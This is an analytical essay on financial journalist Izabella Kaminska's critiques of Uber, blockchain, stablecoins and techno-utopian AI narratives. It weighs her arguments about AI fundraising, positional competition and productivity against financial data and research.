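# Izabella Kaminska's critique of techno-utopian narratives about artificial intelligence

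## Kaminska's career and her earlier criticism of crypto and tech companies

Izabella Kaminska is a financial journalist who has spent much of her career testing what technology companies tell investors and the public, and she now does the same with claims about artificial intelligence (AI). Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Many people in the industry expect them to raise productivity, make goods abundant and lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people can. Such expectations often form a techno-utopian narrative, a story in which a new technology by itself brings general prosperity or solves society's main problems. Kaminska uses AI and defends its usefulness against colleagues who dismiss it, but she doubts it will have the effects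 most people expect and reads many of the promises as a way of raising capital. She said much the same of Uber and blockchain years before ChatGPT appeared. Some of those judgements held up and one was badly wrong, which matters for how far to trust her on AI.

### From gas markets to FT Alphaville

Kaminska began in 2001 as a junior reporter on the Warsaw Business Journal, according to The Blind Spot's *About Us*. She then worked for a business paper in Azerbaijan, freelanced from Kabul in 2003 and joined the oil company BP as an associate editor of its internal magazine. After the Reuters graduate trainee programme, she covered European natural gas for Platts, a news and pricing service for commodity markets, and produced Squawk Box for CNBC in London. She then spent thirteen years at the Financial Times. From 2017 to 2022 she edited FT Alphaville, the paper's blog for people who work in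 markets, where she also wrote about robots and post-scarcity.

When she left, she founded The Blind Spot, a site for finance and media stories that she thinks other journalists miss. From February 2023 until the end of 2025 she was also senior finance editor at Politico Europe.

Her years in commodities seem to have shaped how she argues. She tends to ask what a new company or currency costs to supply and who bears that cost. She also treats enthusiasm as cyclical. In an article on blockchain, excerpted in climateerinvest's *The FT's Izabella Kaminska Gives An Overview Of The State Of Blockchain* (2016), she compared financial hype to fads in fashion and music, and recalled that as a schoolgirl she dropped an indie band once students in the year below started listening to it.

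### Uber and the price of a cheap ride

Kaminska was an early critic of the ride-hailing company Uber. Hubert Horan, a transport analyst who became its most thorough critic, credits her and the technology journalist Sarah Lacy with criticizing the company before he did (Low, 2021). In September 2016 investors valued Uber at $62.5 billion. climateerinvest's *The FT's Izabella Kaminska Asks* (2016) reproduces a long extract from her FT Alphaville article on that valuation. She described Uber as promising anybody a chauffeur at any hour for about the price of public transport, while still earning investors a return.

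Kaminska argued that technology could not explain Uber's low fares, because ordinary taxi firms had access to the same ride-hailing technology. She attributed the fares to investors subsidising customers and drivers working for less than their costs. Drivers also carried risks that would otherwise have sat on Uber's balance sheet, and most of them lacked the scale or expertise to manage those risks well. She concluded that the real source of the company's innovations "is and always has been cheap money".

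Part of Kaminska's argument concerned idle time. If a car is always to be available, the fleet must be large enough for the busiest hour, which leaves cars idle at quieter times. Conventional taxis keep prices steadier through the day, so off-peak fares help pay for peak service, and passengers accept a shortage of cabs at the busiest times. Uber charges more at the peak and uses the surplus to keep spare drivers waiting off-peak. Kaminska said this required one spare driver for every potential rider at peak times. That is surely too high, since one driver can serve several passengers in an hour and riders do not all travel at once, but her point about idle labour holds even at a lower ratio.

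She returned to the subject that December in "The Taxi Unicorn's New Clothes", which the economist Brad DeLong (2016) excerpted in *Should-Read*. She used Horan's figures, which showed that Uber lost $2 billion on revenue of $1.4 billion in the year to September 2015. Revenue therefore covered 41 per cent of Uber's $3.4 billion in costs, and Horan concluded that passengers were paying only 41 per cent of what their trips cost. That conclusion is doubtful, because Uber's revenue today is about a quarter of what customers spend on its platform, and much of the rest goes to drivers and other suppliers. If the 2015 revenue figure also left out those payments, passengers were covering well over 41 per cent of the cost of their trips, though Uber still lost $2 billion.

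Kaminska's own contribution to that article was to dispute Silicon Valley's assumption that Uber would become profitable once its competitors were gone. "Costs are costs", she argued, and people who can take a bus or walk will do so if the break-even fare is too high. She had also talked to one of Uber's earliest London drivers, who had formed a syndicate that owned its cars jointly and could keep them on the road around the clock. Even this syndicate's profitability halved when Uber raised its cut from 20 to 28 per cent.

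By 2019 she was applying the argument to "unicorns" in general, the private start-ups that investors value at more than $1 billion. Many of them, she said in the spiked interview *Uber and out* (2019), were losing money in the belief that they would one day monopolise a market and raise prices. She thought this was a poor bet for Uber because anyone can copy an app. She did not expect self-driving cars to save the company either. Uber's advantage had been that it owned no assets, and a robot fleet would be a very large asset that somebody had to buy, maintain and keep busy. Car rental, the nearest comparison, had tiny margins. Similarly, she argued that Airbnb rooms scattered across a city need more staff than the same number of rooms in a hotel, which keeps its rooms, keys and cleaners on one site. But when asked whether Uber would ever make money, she said it was "a bit early to tell".

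Three years later that caution was gone. In July 2022 the Guardian published the Uber Files, a leak of internal documents about Uber's lobbying. Horan and Kaminska (2022), in *Can Uber Ever Deliver?*, complained that the coverage had missed the economics. They counted $31 billion of losses to the end of 2021 and called the business model "incapable of generating sustainable profits". They argued that Uber used lobbying and publicity to hide those economics from investors and cities and to make its victory look inevitable.

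That forecast was wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Uber had net income of $6.62 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A tax benefit supplied $4.9 billion of it, but the following year's figures included no such benefit. secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026) reports an operating profit of $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 30 per cent more than a year before. Customers took 4.1 billion trips, up 16 per cent, so they had not gone back to the bus as she expected. The operating profit was a little over 2 per cent of the $59.8 billion that customers spent. Kaminska had granted in the 2019 interview that a low-margin business can work at scale, but she seems to have given that concession too little weight.

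Uber's later profits refute only part of the case against the company. Changing Lanes' *Whatever Happened to the Uber Bezzle?* separates several claims that Horan had treated as one. He argued that without subsidy Uber could cover its costs only at fares nobody would pay, and that profit was impossible; the accounts now contradict both claims. He also argued that its costs depended on a temporary gap in the rules on licensing, insurance and the status of drivers, which profits alone cannot confirm or refute. Nor do the profits undermine Kaminska's description of how the company grew, on investors' money and at fares that later rose. The 2022 article is her last known verdict on Uber.

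### Banks and the blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions shared by many parties so that no single one controls it. Bitcoin, a digital currency without a central issuer, runs on one. By 2015 large banks had begun to praise blockchains, and Kaminska gave her explanation for this in an FT Alphaville article that May. leconomistamascherato's *Exposing the "If we call it a blockchain* (2015) reproduces the article.

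Her reasoning began with the supply of financial assets, which banks create at almost no cost. Each bank gains in the short run by creating more than the others expect, but if all of them do so, the assets lose value. Somebody has to limit supply, and in an ordinary national system the central bank does this by rationing liquidity. She called this a cartel and thought governments had good reason to allow it. The Federal Reserve's control is incomplete, however, because banks also create and lend dollars, known as eurodollars, outside the United States and beyond its supervision. To operate without the Fed, an offshore dollar market would need very strict discipline among its members, and a shared ledger might provide it.

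In Kaminska's view, the technology offered the banks "cartel management for groups that don't trust each other". She suspected that the word "technology" might also lead competition authorities to ignore such coordination. She drew an analogy with mining, where the chief executive of Glencore had just blamed a fall in the company's share price on rivals who produced too much. She argued from incentives, showing why banks might want such a tool, but produced no evidence that any of them had planned one.

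Four years later, in *Occam's blockchain shaver*, Kaminska (2019) checked the public promises against results by comparing three McKinsey reports. In December 2015, the consultants predicted rapid uptake once the industry had overcome some "adoption challenges". In June 2018, they still saw the potential to reshape capital markets dramatically, and pointed to $1 billion of venture capital for blockchain start-ups in 2017 and $5 billion raised through sales of new crypto tokens. By January 2019, they wrote that evidence of a practical, scalable use was "thin on the ground" despite billions of dollars of investment. Kaminska remarked that the caveat and the headline had changed places. When a reader congratulated her in the comments, she replied that blockchain was "not dead yet", since McKinsey still said it might prove revolutionary.

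McKinsey's retreat supports Kaminska's doubts about the technology's promise more than her theory of the motive behind it. A ledger that helped banks run a cartel would have been useful to them, but McKinsey reported that hardly anyone had found a use that made sense at scale.

### Bitcoin and a partial change of mind

Kaminska also questioned whether bitcoin could serve the ordinary functions of money. One 2015 article, quoted in DSHR's Blog's *Alphaville on Bitcoin* (2015), dealt with liens, which are creditors' claims over property. If the television gangster Tony Soprano lent out bitcoins on his usual terms, the network would record that the coins had moved, but it could not distinguish coins that carried such a debt from coins that did not.

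Bitcoin survived all the same, and Kaminska publicly revised her view of its purpose. *Izabella Kaminska on Synthesising Trust* is an interview she gave to the technology critic Evgeny Morozov as she was leaving the Financial Times. In it she stood by everything she had written about crypto and remained "incredibly cynical" about most of its projects. She still considered Bitcoin inefficient, unsustainable and hard to use, but she now saw it as a "backup of last resort" in case war, embargoes or technical failure split the global financial system. She said that a payment system that resists censorship can finance great harm, but that it also limits what an authoritarian government can do to its opponents, who need money to operate. She admitted "begrudgingly" that she would rather live in a world that had the option.

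This concession changes the standard by which she judged bitcoin. Her earlier criticism had treated it as a working part of the financial system, where it did badly, but an insurance policy can be slow and expensive and still be worth having. She still worried that bitcoin had served as bait to draw people into digital money that is easier to monitor, since intermediaries have to report on their users if they want to deal with the banking system. She also thought El Salvador had made a big mistake in imposing bitcoin as official currency, because its beauty lay in being voluntary.

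Her view of decentralised finance (DeFi), which tries to replace banks and brokers with software, had hardly softened. She explained it to Morozov through an episode of the cartoon South Park in which a boy buys a theme park so that he can enjoy the rides without queuing. He needs staff, so he lets in paying customers to cover their wages, then needs more staff to look after the customers, and ends up with queues again. She argued that DeFi similarly removes the middleman and restarts the system from nothing, but the old costs return because it has found no cheaper way to do the middleman's work, which consists largely of being trusted. Software can stand in for trust only by adding checks and complexity, and the more it adds, the more a user saves by going back to a trusted intermediary.

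Kaminska thought "blockchain fetishism" had eased a little by then, partly because adding a blockchain to a product no longer guaranteed a boost to marketing or fund-raising. Central banks were pressing ahead with digital currencies that used very little blockchain technology.

### Stablecoins as part of the monetary system

In 2023 a bitcoin conference in Amsterdam listed Kaminska among its speakers, and most of her crypto coverage since has dealt with stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually the dollar. She writes a daily newsletter about them, The Peg. Reletter's directory entry, *The Peg*, lists recent issues on topics including the Bank of England's plans to relax its stablecoin rules, the operating margins of the issuer Circle, and the privacy worries of banks that might use public blockchains. According to the entry, she sees stablecoins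 as "the second coming of eurodollars" and thinks they need the same close attention.

The comparison goes back to her May 2015 article, which already treated dollars beyond the Fed's reach as the main problem and a shared ledger as one possible way to police them. Like those offshore dollars, stablecoins are private claims on the dollar that can circulate outside the United States. She has kept the framework, and stablecoins fit it better than the banks' blockchains did.

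Much of the interest in stablecoins comes from seigniorage, the profit an issuer makes because money costs less to create than it is worth. A company that takes in a dollar, issues a token for it and pays the holder no interest can invest the dollar and keep the return. The Blind Spot has reported warnings from academics that stablecoins will move this profit from governments to private firms. In a piece that treats stablecoins as stabilisation programmes for the West, it also described the Genius Act, the American law on stablecoins, as a signal to markets that issuers' promises to hold the peg are credible.

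In another piece for The Blind Spot, Kaminska argues that seigniorage, possibly from stablecoins, is the most credible way to pay for neutral journalism in the public interest.

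## AI promises as a means of raising capital

AI companies need far more capital than Uber or any blockchain start-up did. Critics often argue that they raise it by promising AGI and abundance, a state in which goods and services are so cheap to produce that scarcity no longer limits most people. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building AI costs more than current revenue supplies.
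2. Investors make up the difference because they expect a very large future market.
3. Forecasts of AGI and abundance create that expectation.
4. So the forecasts serve fundraising, whether or not they are true.

The conclusion is only about the effect of the forecasts. Showing that anybody makes them in order to raise money would require evidence about intentions, and showing that they are false would require evidence about the technology. A founder could raise billions on a forecast that he believes and that later comes true.

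### What Kaminska claims about AI

Kaminska does not fully develop this argument about AI in any of her known articles or interviews. She comes closest in two asides in *AI's trillion-dollar Snow Crash problem*, her newsletter for The Blind Spot of 17 August 2025.

In an aside about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, Kaminska wrote that AI could add enough value to justify the company's valuation only if people used it solely to increase real output, for example by making factories more productive and houses cheaper to build, or if it manipulated most users into settling for less. She doubted that investors' expectations would come true, but did not discuss who had created those expectations or why.

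Kaminska has also written about technology executives, some of whom she knows, who tell people to run their white papers through a chatbot if they don't understand them. She wrote that it is "a major system failure" if such people have raised millions on an idea they cannot explain in person. This implies that people can raise money on a story without much scrutiny. But she did not say that these executives ran AI companies or had promised anybody AGI, and her complaint applies to the investors at least as much as to the founders.

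In the newsletter, Kaminska also reports that two former colleagues told her over drinks that the AI hype would probably turn out to be a "scam". She argued with them, saying that she had once shared their doubts but that newer versions of ChatGPT had improved enough to help her with her writing. Later in the piece she conceded that they might be right, though her reason was that AI might limit itself, whatever its makers intended.

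Kaminska doubts the forecasts about AI and hints that some founders raise money too easily, but she does not claim that companies predict AGI in order to raise money. She and Horan did make a similar claim about Uber, accusing the company of using publicity to hide its economics from investors. Reading AI companies' promises in the same way extends her method to a case where she has not fully applied it.

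Parts of the same newsletter make that extension harder. Kaminska describes investors and executives who have become disoriented through long use of chatbots, and wonders whether Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is among the "one-shotted", slang for people whose judgement a chatbot has captured. But she adds that the top of Silicon Valley is "wise to the problem", so it is hard to tell whether she thinks Altman is deluded or well informed. Both remarks concern the effects of chatbots on their users, not forecasts of AGI. Still, an executive who has fallen for his own product seems more likely to believe his claims about it than to be making them just to sell it.

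The fundraising argument can hold even if founders believe their promises. Investors may well prefer founders who promise the biggest market and plainly mean it, so the industry could fill up with sincere believers without anybody planning a deception. Sincere belief would, however, rule out the claim that executives know their promises are empty. Kaminska's 2015 article on banks and blockchain similarly identified an incentive without establishing intent.

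### How well current finance fits the premises

OpenAI fits the first premise well. The technology critic Ed Zitron, in *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 2)*, reports from its audited accounts that it spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, a loss of about $21 billion. Figures for early 2026 come from cnyes' *大空頭1.5萬字長文引爭論*, a Chinese summary of another essay by Zitron. It puts first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, already 44 per cent of the total for the whole of 2025. But it also says that OpenAI used up $3.7 billion of cash in those three months and expected to use $17 billion over the year, against $9 billion in 2025. (Its figure for the 2025 net loss is $38.5 billion, which presumably includes items beyond the gap between revenue and spending.)

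According to *The OpenAI Bubble*, by Where's Your Ed At, OpenAI planned to spend at least $50 billion on computing in 2026 and could afford it only because of a $122 billion funding round. Other AI companies also depend on investors. The Market Monetarist's *The Prophets of Silicon Valley* (2026) says the leading AI companies' own projections show no positive cash flow until the late 2020s at the earliest.

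The premise is weaker for the technology giants that build most of the data centres. *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’* (Thompson, 2026) cites forecasts that put private spending on AI in 2026 at more than $700 billion. Morgan Stanley expected big technology companies to spend about $3 trillion on AI infrastructure in the years to 2028 and to cover half of it from their own cash flow (Michigan Public, 2025). The other half must come from outside, but companies that put $1.5 trillion of their own cash into a forecast are probably not repeating it just to attract investors. Their managers may be wrong, or afraid of falling behind a rival, but they have acted on the forecast themselves.

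Investors have supplied the money. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), calculated that AI accounted for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of corporate debt, and 87 per cent of venture capital funding. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026), stock market listings could value OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at $1 trillion each. For OpenAI, that would be more than forty times its annualised first-quarter revenue. Such a price would make sense only if shareholders expected the business to grow much larger.

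Unlike shareholders, bondholders receive only interest and principal, even if AI transforms the economy. A company with a profitable older business may be able to repay them even if its AI projects disappoint. The second premise therefore applies better to shareholders in OpenAI than to lenders to Microsoft or Google. But lenders to companies that depend on AI do need the market to keep growing. The analyst Gil Luria told Michigan Public that if growth merely steadied, the industry would soon have too much capacity and these lenders would lose money.

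The third premise, that forecasts of AGI and abundance create these expectations, has the least evidence behind it, though the promises are certainly part of the pitch. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI's supposed power to transform society "central to their sales pitch for investment". An essay in New Left Review describes a "perfect legend" in which humanity's future is at stake, the wrong people must not win, and the companies are too important to be allowed to fail. It estimates that Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Meta and Amazon have spent $1.9 trillion since 2020 under the legend's influence, and remarks that "a legend is not a business model". In March 2025, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that many researchers in the field regarded company leaders' talk of imminent AGI as marketing spin. Models have improved enormously since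 then, so the researchers' judgement is a poor guide to whether the forecasts are false now.

Investors make such promises too. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in which he called "techno-capital" an engine of perpetual growth and abundance and looked forward to a take-off in machine intelligence (Fortune, 2023). His firm invests in technology companies, so he had a financial interest in the promise. But according to the critics, investors like him are also among the people the promise is meant to persuade.

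None of this measures how much money investors would have provided without talk of AGI. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and an investor could extrapolate from that without any opinion about AGI. A $1 trillion valuation does require investors to expect a far bigger market, but expecting AI to take over much of ordinary office work might be enough. The AGI forecasts probably help to raise money, but how much is unknown, and the strength of the argument depends on the size of that effect.

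Some AI revenue begins as investment, so revenue is not a fully independent check on the story either. Nvidia makes very large profits and does not need investors to cover its costs, but some of its customers' customers do. Nvidia said in a quarterly earnings report that one AI company had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Where's Your Ed At identifies that company as OpenAI. Money that investors put into OpenAI can therefore pass through a cloud company and appear in Nvidia's results as demand for chips. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that has put at least $20 billion into OpenAI's latest round, also provided $867 million of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, about 6.6 per cent of the total.

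These purchases may be perfectly genuine. But if investors lost confidence, the funding and part of the revenue would fall together.

When Kaminska commented on Nvidia's valuation, she asked whether AI would add enough value to the wider economy. Nvidia's profits support its share price but do not answer that question, because a chipmaker can earn excellent profits for years while its customers are still finding out whether AI is valuable to them.

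### Crypto, Uber and the comparison with AI

Kaminska's history makes crypto a natural comparison for AI, but similar publicity is weak evidence that AI will crash too. Technology companies spent twice as much on advertising at the 2026 Super Bowl as they had at the "Crypto Bowl" of 2022, according to the investment blog Humble Student of the Markets (2026). Crypto prices collapsed later in 2022, but that was a different industry, and the adverts were aimed at people who might use the products.

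One objection is that AI companies have real products and, in some cases, very large profits. The finance professor Lily Fang makes a similar argument in INSEAD Knowledge. She grants that American shares look nearly as expensive as they did at the peak of the dotcom boom. They traded at about 40 times their average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years, compared with 45 times in 1999. But loss-making newcomers drove up valuations then, whereas highly profitable companies such as Nvidia and Google are doing so now.

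AI also does far better than blockchain on Kaminska's 2019 test of whether practical use had followed the promises. It has hundreds of millions of users, including Kaminska.

A useful technology can still ruin its investors. The economics writer Blakeley compares the AI boom with the railway boom of the 1840s and quotes the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on earlier bubbles. According to the bank, each involved a "genuine technological breakthrough" that attracted more capital than its commercial returns could justify. Thompson can therefore say that the evidence for an AI bubble has become both much stronger and much weaker. Better technology makes the products more valuable but also encourages companies to spend more on them.

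Uber is a closer comparison than crypto. People wanted its rides, and investors helped to pay for them. The Market Monetarist argues that investors subsidise AI in the same way, so that businesses now pay much less for it than it costs to produce. OpenAI's revenue covered 38 per cent of its spending in 2025, close to Uber's 41 per cent a decade earlier.

That does not mean OpenAI's customers paid 38 per cent of the cost of what they used. Much of an AI company's spending goes on research and on training future models, which it could in principle cut without switching off the current ones. A low ratio also does not rule out future profits, as Kaminska and Horan's failed forecast about Uber demonstrates. It does show who is paying for the growth, and that part of her case against Uber held up.

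### Does calling it hype miss the point?

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who are severe critics of AI, think this line of criticism focuses on the wrong problem. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it cannot. They accept that there is plenty of it, but argue that most of the harm from AI would remain if every false promise disappeared.

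One of their examples is "Catch and Revoke", a programme in which the US State Department uses AI to search social media for grounds to cancel visas. The system will flag some of the wrong people. But they argue that if the aim is to deport more people and frighten others into silence, such mistakes do not undermine that aim and may even help, because nobody can be sure of being safe.

Blix and Glimmer argue that AI can replace skilled workers without matching them if it is cheap enough for its quality, much as flat-pack furniture and fast fashion took customers from better-made goods. Even the possibility of replacement weakens workers' position when they bargain over wages, so an advertisement that promises investors an automated workforce is also a threat to workers. Blix and Glimmer say they have no use for terms that only warn investors about bad investments.

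This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that proving the forecasts false settles the matter. It is weaker against the fundraising argument, which does not require them to be false. Blix and Glimmer themselves say the sales pitch is aimed at investors and corporate customers, which is close to the argument's third premise. They base their claim about wages on reasoning about supply and demand, and offer no measurements of what has happened to pay.

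Who pays for AI also matters to the workers it might replace. If investors are holding down its price, employers are comparing wages with an artificially cheap substitute. If investors stopped, the price would have to rise unless the cost of running the models had fallen enough by then, and some of the jobs that looked replaceable might not be. Uber's drivers and passengers went through something similar when the company began to need a profit.

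## Whether AI will bring productivity and abundance

Forecasts that help companies to raise money may still come true. In July 2025, Kaminska thought of her own reason for doubting the forecasts about AI. She wrote in The Blind Spot the next month that the two former colleagues who expected AI to turn out to be a scam never used it, saw no use for it in their work and doubted that the public used it much either. She told them that ChatGPT helped her to write and could process her own notes, though she still didn't trust it to look things up. She believed it was making her more productive.

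She also called AI "a great leveller", because working-class people could use it to find out where to get advice or who was responsible for a problem, which would help make up for knowing less than the institutions they deal with. One of the colleagues then conceded that AI might put intellectuals like them out of work, and that this might be why they avoided it. Another acquaintance, a well-known columnist, had told her earlier that year that using AI would feel like cheating. Kaminska called this attitude "luxury intellectualism", in which members of an intellectual elite refuse to use AI, or dismiss it, partly to signal their status. They could still be right about the technology, even if this explains why they refuse to use it.

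By the end of that night, Kaminska had decided that AI would change the world less than most people expect. Her colleagues thought it didn't work, whereas she thought it did, but that much of the benefit would cancel out once everybody had it. One colleague had said that words are magic, because people who arrange them well can get what they want. LLMs give everybody that skill, but Kaminska reasoned that they cannot all get what they want at once, "even in a hypothetical abundant society".

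### Jobs that ration status

Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most knowledge jobs exist mainly to decide who gets status and its rewards.
2. There are only so many places, because a place that anybody could have would confer no status.
3. AI improves the performance of everybody who competes for them.
4. So the same number of people succeed as before, and the total gain is small.

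Kaminska makes an exception for "true output generation", which includes better antibiotics and the factories and houses she mentioned in connection with Nvidia.

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called such places positional goods, a term she does not use. A positional good is something whose value depends on others not having it, such as rank or a place at an elite institution. Hirsch contrasted these goods with material ones, which a growing economy can supply to more people. As people become richer, they compete harder for position, and much of their effort cancels out. If more people earn degrees, for example, employers can ask for higher degrees to fill the same jobs.

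If 100 people apply for 10 jobs and all of them use AI to improve their applications, the employer still hires 10 and rejects 90. By contrast, a factory that uses AI to raise its daily output from 100 units to 120 has 20 more to sell, and nobody else ends up with less.

AI can still make the competition more equal in the first case. If it helps weak writers more than strong ones, some of the 10 posts will go to different people, which may well be fairer. So Kaminska can praise AI for helping the disadvantaged and still expect little from it overall. The limit on places also explains why she thought AI might justify Nvidia's valuation by persuading most users to settle for less, since if nobody can add places, more people can be satisfied only if fewer of them want one.

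She went further and predicted "system-wide chaos and impoverishment" if everybody used AI to get ahead. Her premises do not support this, since a contest with the same number of winners leaves society about as well off as before. People become poorer only if the contest itself becomes more expensive. Her example of using AI to write to a London council to contest a parking fine shows how that could happen. One driver who does this saves time and perhaps money, but if every driver does it, the council must pay somebody to read all the letters.

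### Evidence from research and offices

Most of Kaminska's argument rests on the claim that knowledge jobs mainly ration status, but she offers no evidence for it. Her exceptions of factories, houses and antibiotics weaken the claim, because they all depend on knowledge work by engineers, architects and chemists. Chemists compete for a limited number of jobs, but a better antibiotic is useful no matter how many other chemists find one.

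Ordinary office work can have real output too. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents who had it resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled gained most and the most experienced gained little, so Kaminska seems to be right about levelling. But the extra problems solved were real output, because helping one customer took nothing from another.

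Mathematics is an even clearer exception. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The company's model Claude had found the proof under his guidance. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks proofs step by step, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for connecting all the points in a network with the least total length of links. Finding one had been an open problem for decades, and they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. Any number of people can use a theorem at once. The immediate economic value may be small, since the best earlier network algorithms were already almost as fast, but these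 are new results from knowledge work.

The credit for proving a theorem, however, can fall even though the theorem is just as true. That November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu on quantum proofs. The paper would have been a top result of 2025, but Aaronson had almost forgotten it within days of its appearance.

Conferences limit how many papers receive that distinction, and recent events at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, fit Kaminska's argument well. Its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. If the organisers accept as many papers as before, each paper's chance of acceptance has roughly halved. The programme committee said in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without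 understanding them. It limited authors to five submissions, made the submissions public under their authors' names and required a video in which an author explains the work. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a similar proposal for academic hiring, in which committees would consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

AI has made a finished paper a weaker sign of ability, so the committees are asking for signs that are harder to produce with AI. Authors and reviewers spend more time as a result, and Kaminska's prediction of impoverishment depends on this kind of extra work. Still, the longer list of submissions probably also contains more true theorems than before.

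The pressure to compete extends well beyond one conference. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI in their work, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Only 22 per cent of the American respondents thought it would improve the quality of their work. The article argues that science rewards speed and volume, which makes AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that AI tools can advance individual careers while narrowing the range of topics scientists study as a group.

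But scientists in the United States and Britain estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, in a survey of 637 by Codreanu and colleagues (2026) for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders.

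A bottleneck of this sort can keep the total gain small for years, as Kaminska expects, but for a different reason. A laboratory can ease the bottleneck by hiring technicians and buying equipment to test more hypotheses, but the number of places in a top ten is fixed.

The difference matters because the industry's biggest promises are about science. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) lists several. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Altman predicts that it will help to fix the climate and discover "all of physics". Kaminska's argument about status hardly applies to these forecasts, because new medicines and a repaired climate fall under her exception for real output. The time needed for testing is a better reason to doubt Amodei's timetable.

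National statistics cannot yet settle whether AI will bring productivity and abundance. Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour worked. In American business outside farming, it rose 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the late 1940s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter alone, but only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing. Quarterly figures fluctuate, and the bureau gave no causes, so they are weak evidence against Kaminska.

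The statistics also count some spending that she considers wasted. If parents buy more tutoring to help their children compete for a fixed number of university places, measured output rises even though no more children get in.

### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

After making her exception for real output, Kaminska suggests that AI may always turn out "self-limiting and inefficient", and calls this another case of the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that market prices cannot reflect all information, because if they did, nobody would be paid for gathering it.

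In their model, traders can buy a risky asset whose return has two parts. They can learn one part in advance by paying a cost, *c*, and nobody can foresee the other. The paradox then follows in four steps:

1. Some traders pay for the information, and buy when it shows that the asset is cheap.
2. Their buying pushes up the price, so other traders can infer some of the information from the price without paying.
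3. If the price revealed all of it, the traders who had paid would do no better than the rest and would have wasted *c*. They would stop paying.
4. If nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and a single trader who did pay could profit.

The market settles somewhere in between. Random changes in the supply of the asset also move its price, and they hide just enough of the information for it to be worth buying. Leaving interest aside, the balance is

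*c* = ln(*V* / *v*) / 2*a*

Here *V* is the variance of the return, a measure of uncertainty, for a trader who sees only the price, *v* is the variance for a trader who has also bought the information, and *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk. If the price fully revealed the information, *V* would equal *v*, the right-hand side would be zero, and nobody would pay for the information.

Kaminska does not explain how this applies to AI. She probably means that AI, like private information, is most valuable to people whose rivals lack it. That part of the analogy holds, because in the model the advantage of being informed shrinks as more traders buy the information.

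The rest of the analogy is weaker. Traders in the model stop buying information because it costs too much. When the cost, *c*, falls, more of them buy it and prices become more accurate, so cheap AI ought to make a market more efficient. Traders who don't buy information also get part of the benefit by watching the price. A job applicant who avoids AI gets no such benefit from his rivals' better letters, and he has a strong reason to start using it himself. His position is closer to that of a country in an arms race, which must keep spending because its rival does.

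The paradox fits Kaminska's own trade, journalism, much better. Journalists spend money to find things out. If a chatbot passes on their findings for free, fewer publications can afford to keep reporting, and the chatbot has less new material to draw on. Kaminska does not make this argument, but she opens the same newsletter by asking how an independent news organisation can add value in the age of AI. Her ideas include meetings with readers and war stories told around a campfire, which she says AI will never pick up, "by design". An informed trader in the model would have a similar reason to keep his information out of the price.

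Kaminska had earlier noticed the opposite, a sudden abundance of revealing news, and wondered whether AI was helping everybody to "join the dots", according to the summary of The Blind Spot's *The proliferation of dual-use corporations* (September 2024). In the model's terms, AI would have increased the supply of information by lowering its cost.

### Robots and post-scarcity, 2012 to 2014

Kaminska was once much more open to the idea of abundance. *Robots coming over here, taking our jobs* (Hern, 2013) credits her as one of the first writers to convey how much automation might change the economy, and quotes a passage of hers from August 2012, when the American economy was growing again without creating many jobs. In it, she asked whether technology had already produced so much abundance that companies could not hire everybody without driving up labour costs and destroying their profits.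 If so, unemployment would have to stay higher to protect the returns on capital.

The economics blogger Steve Randy Waldman disputed her use of the word in a 2013 Interfluidity post, *The mother of invention*. He argued that businesses saw a glut because the people who needed more goods had no money to buy them, and that goods were still scarce compared with what people in general needed. He added that spreading purchasing power more widely would use up the spare capacity and encourage new inventions, since entrepreneurs work for customers who can pay.

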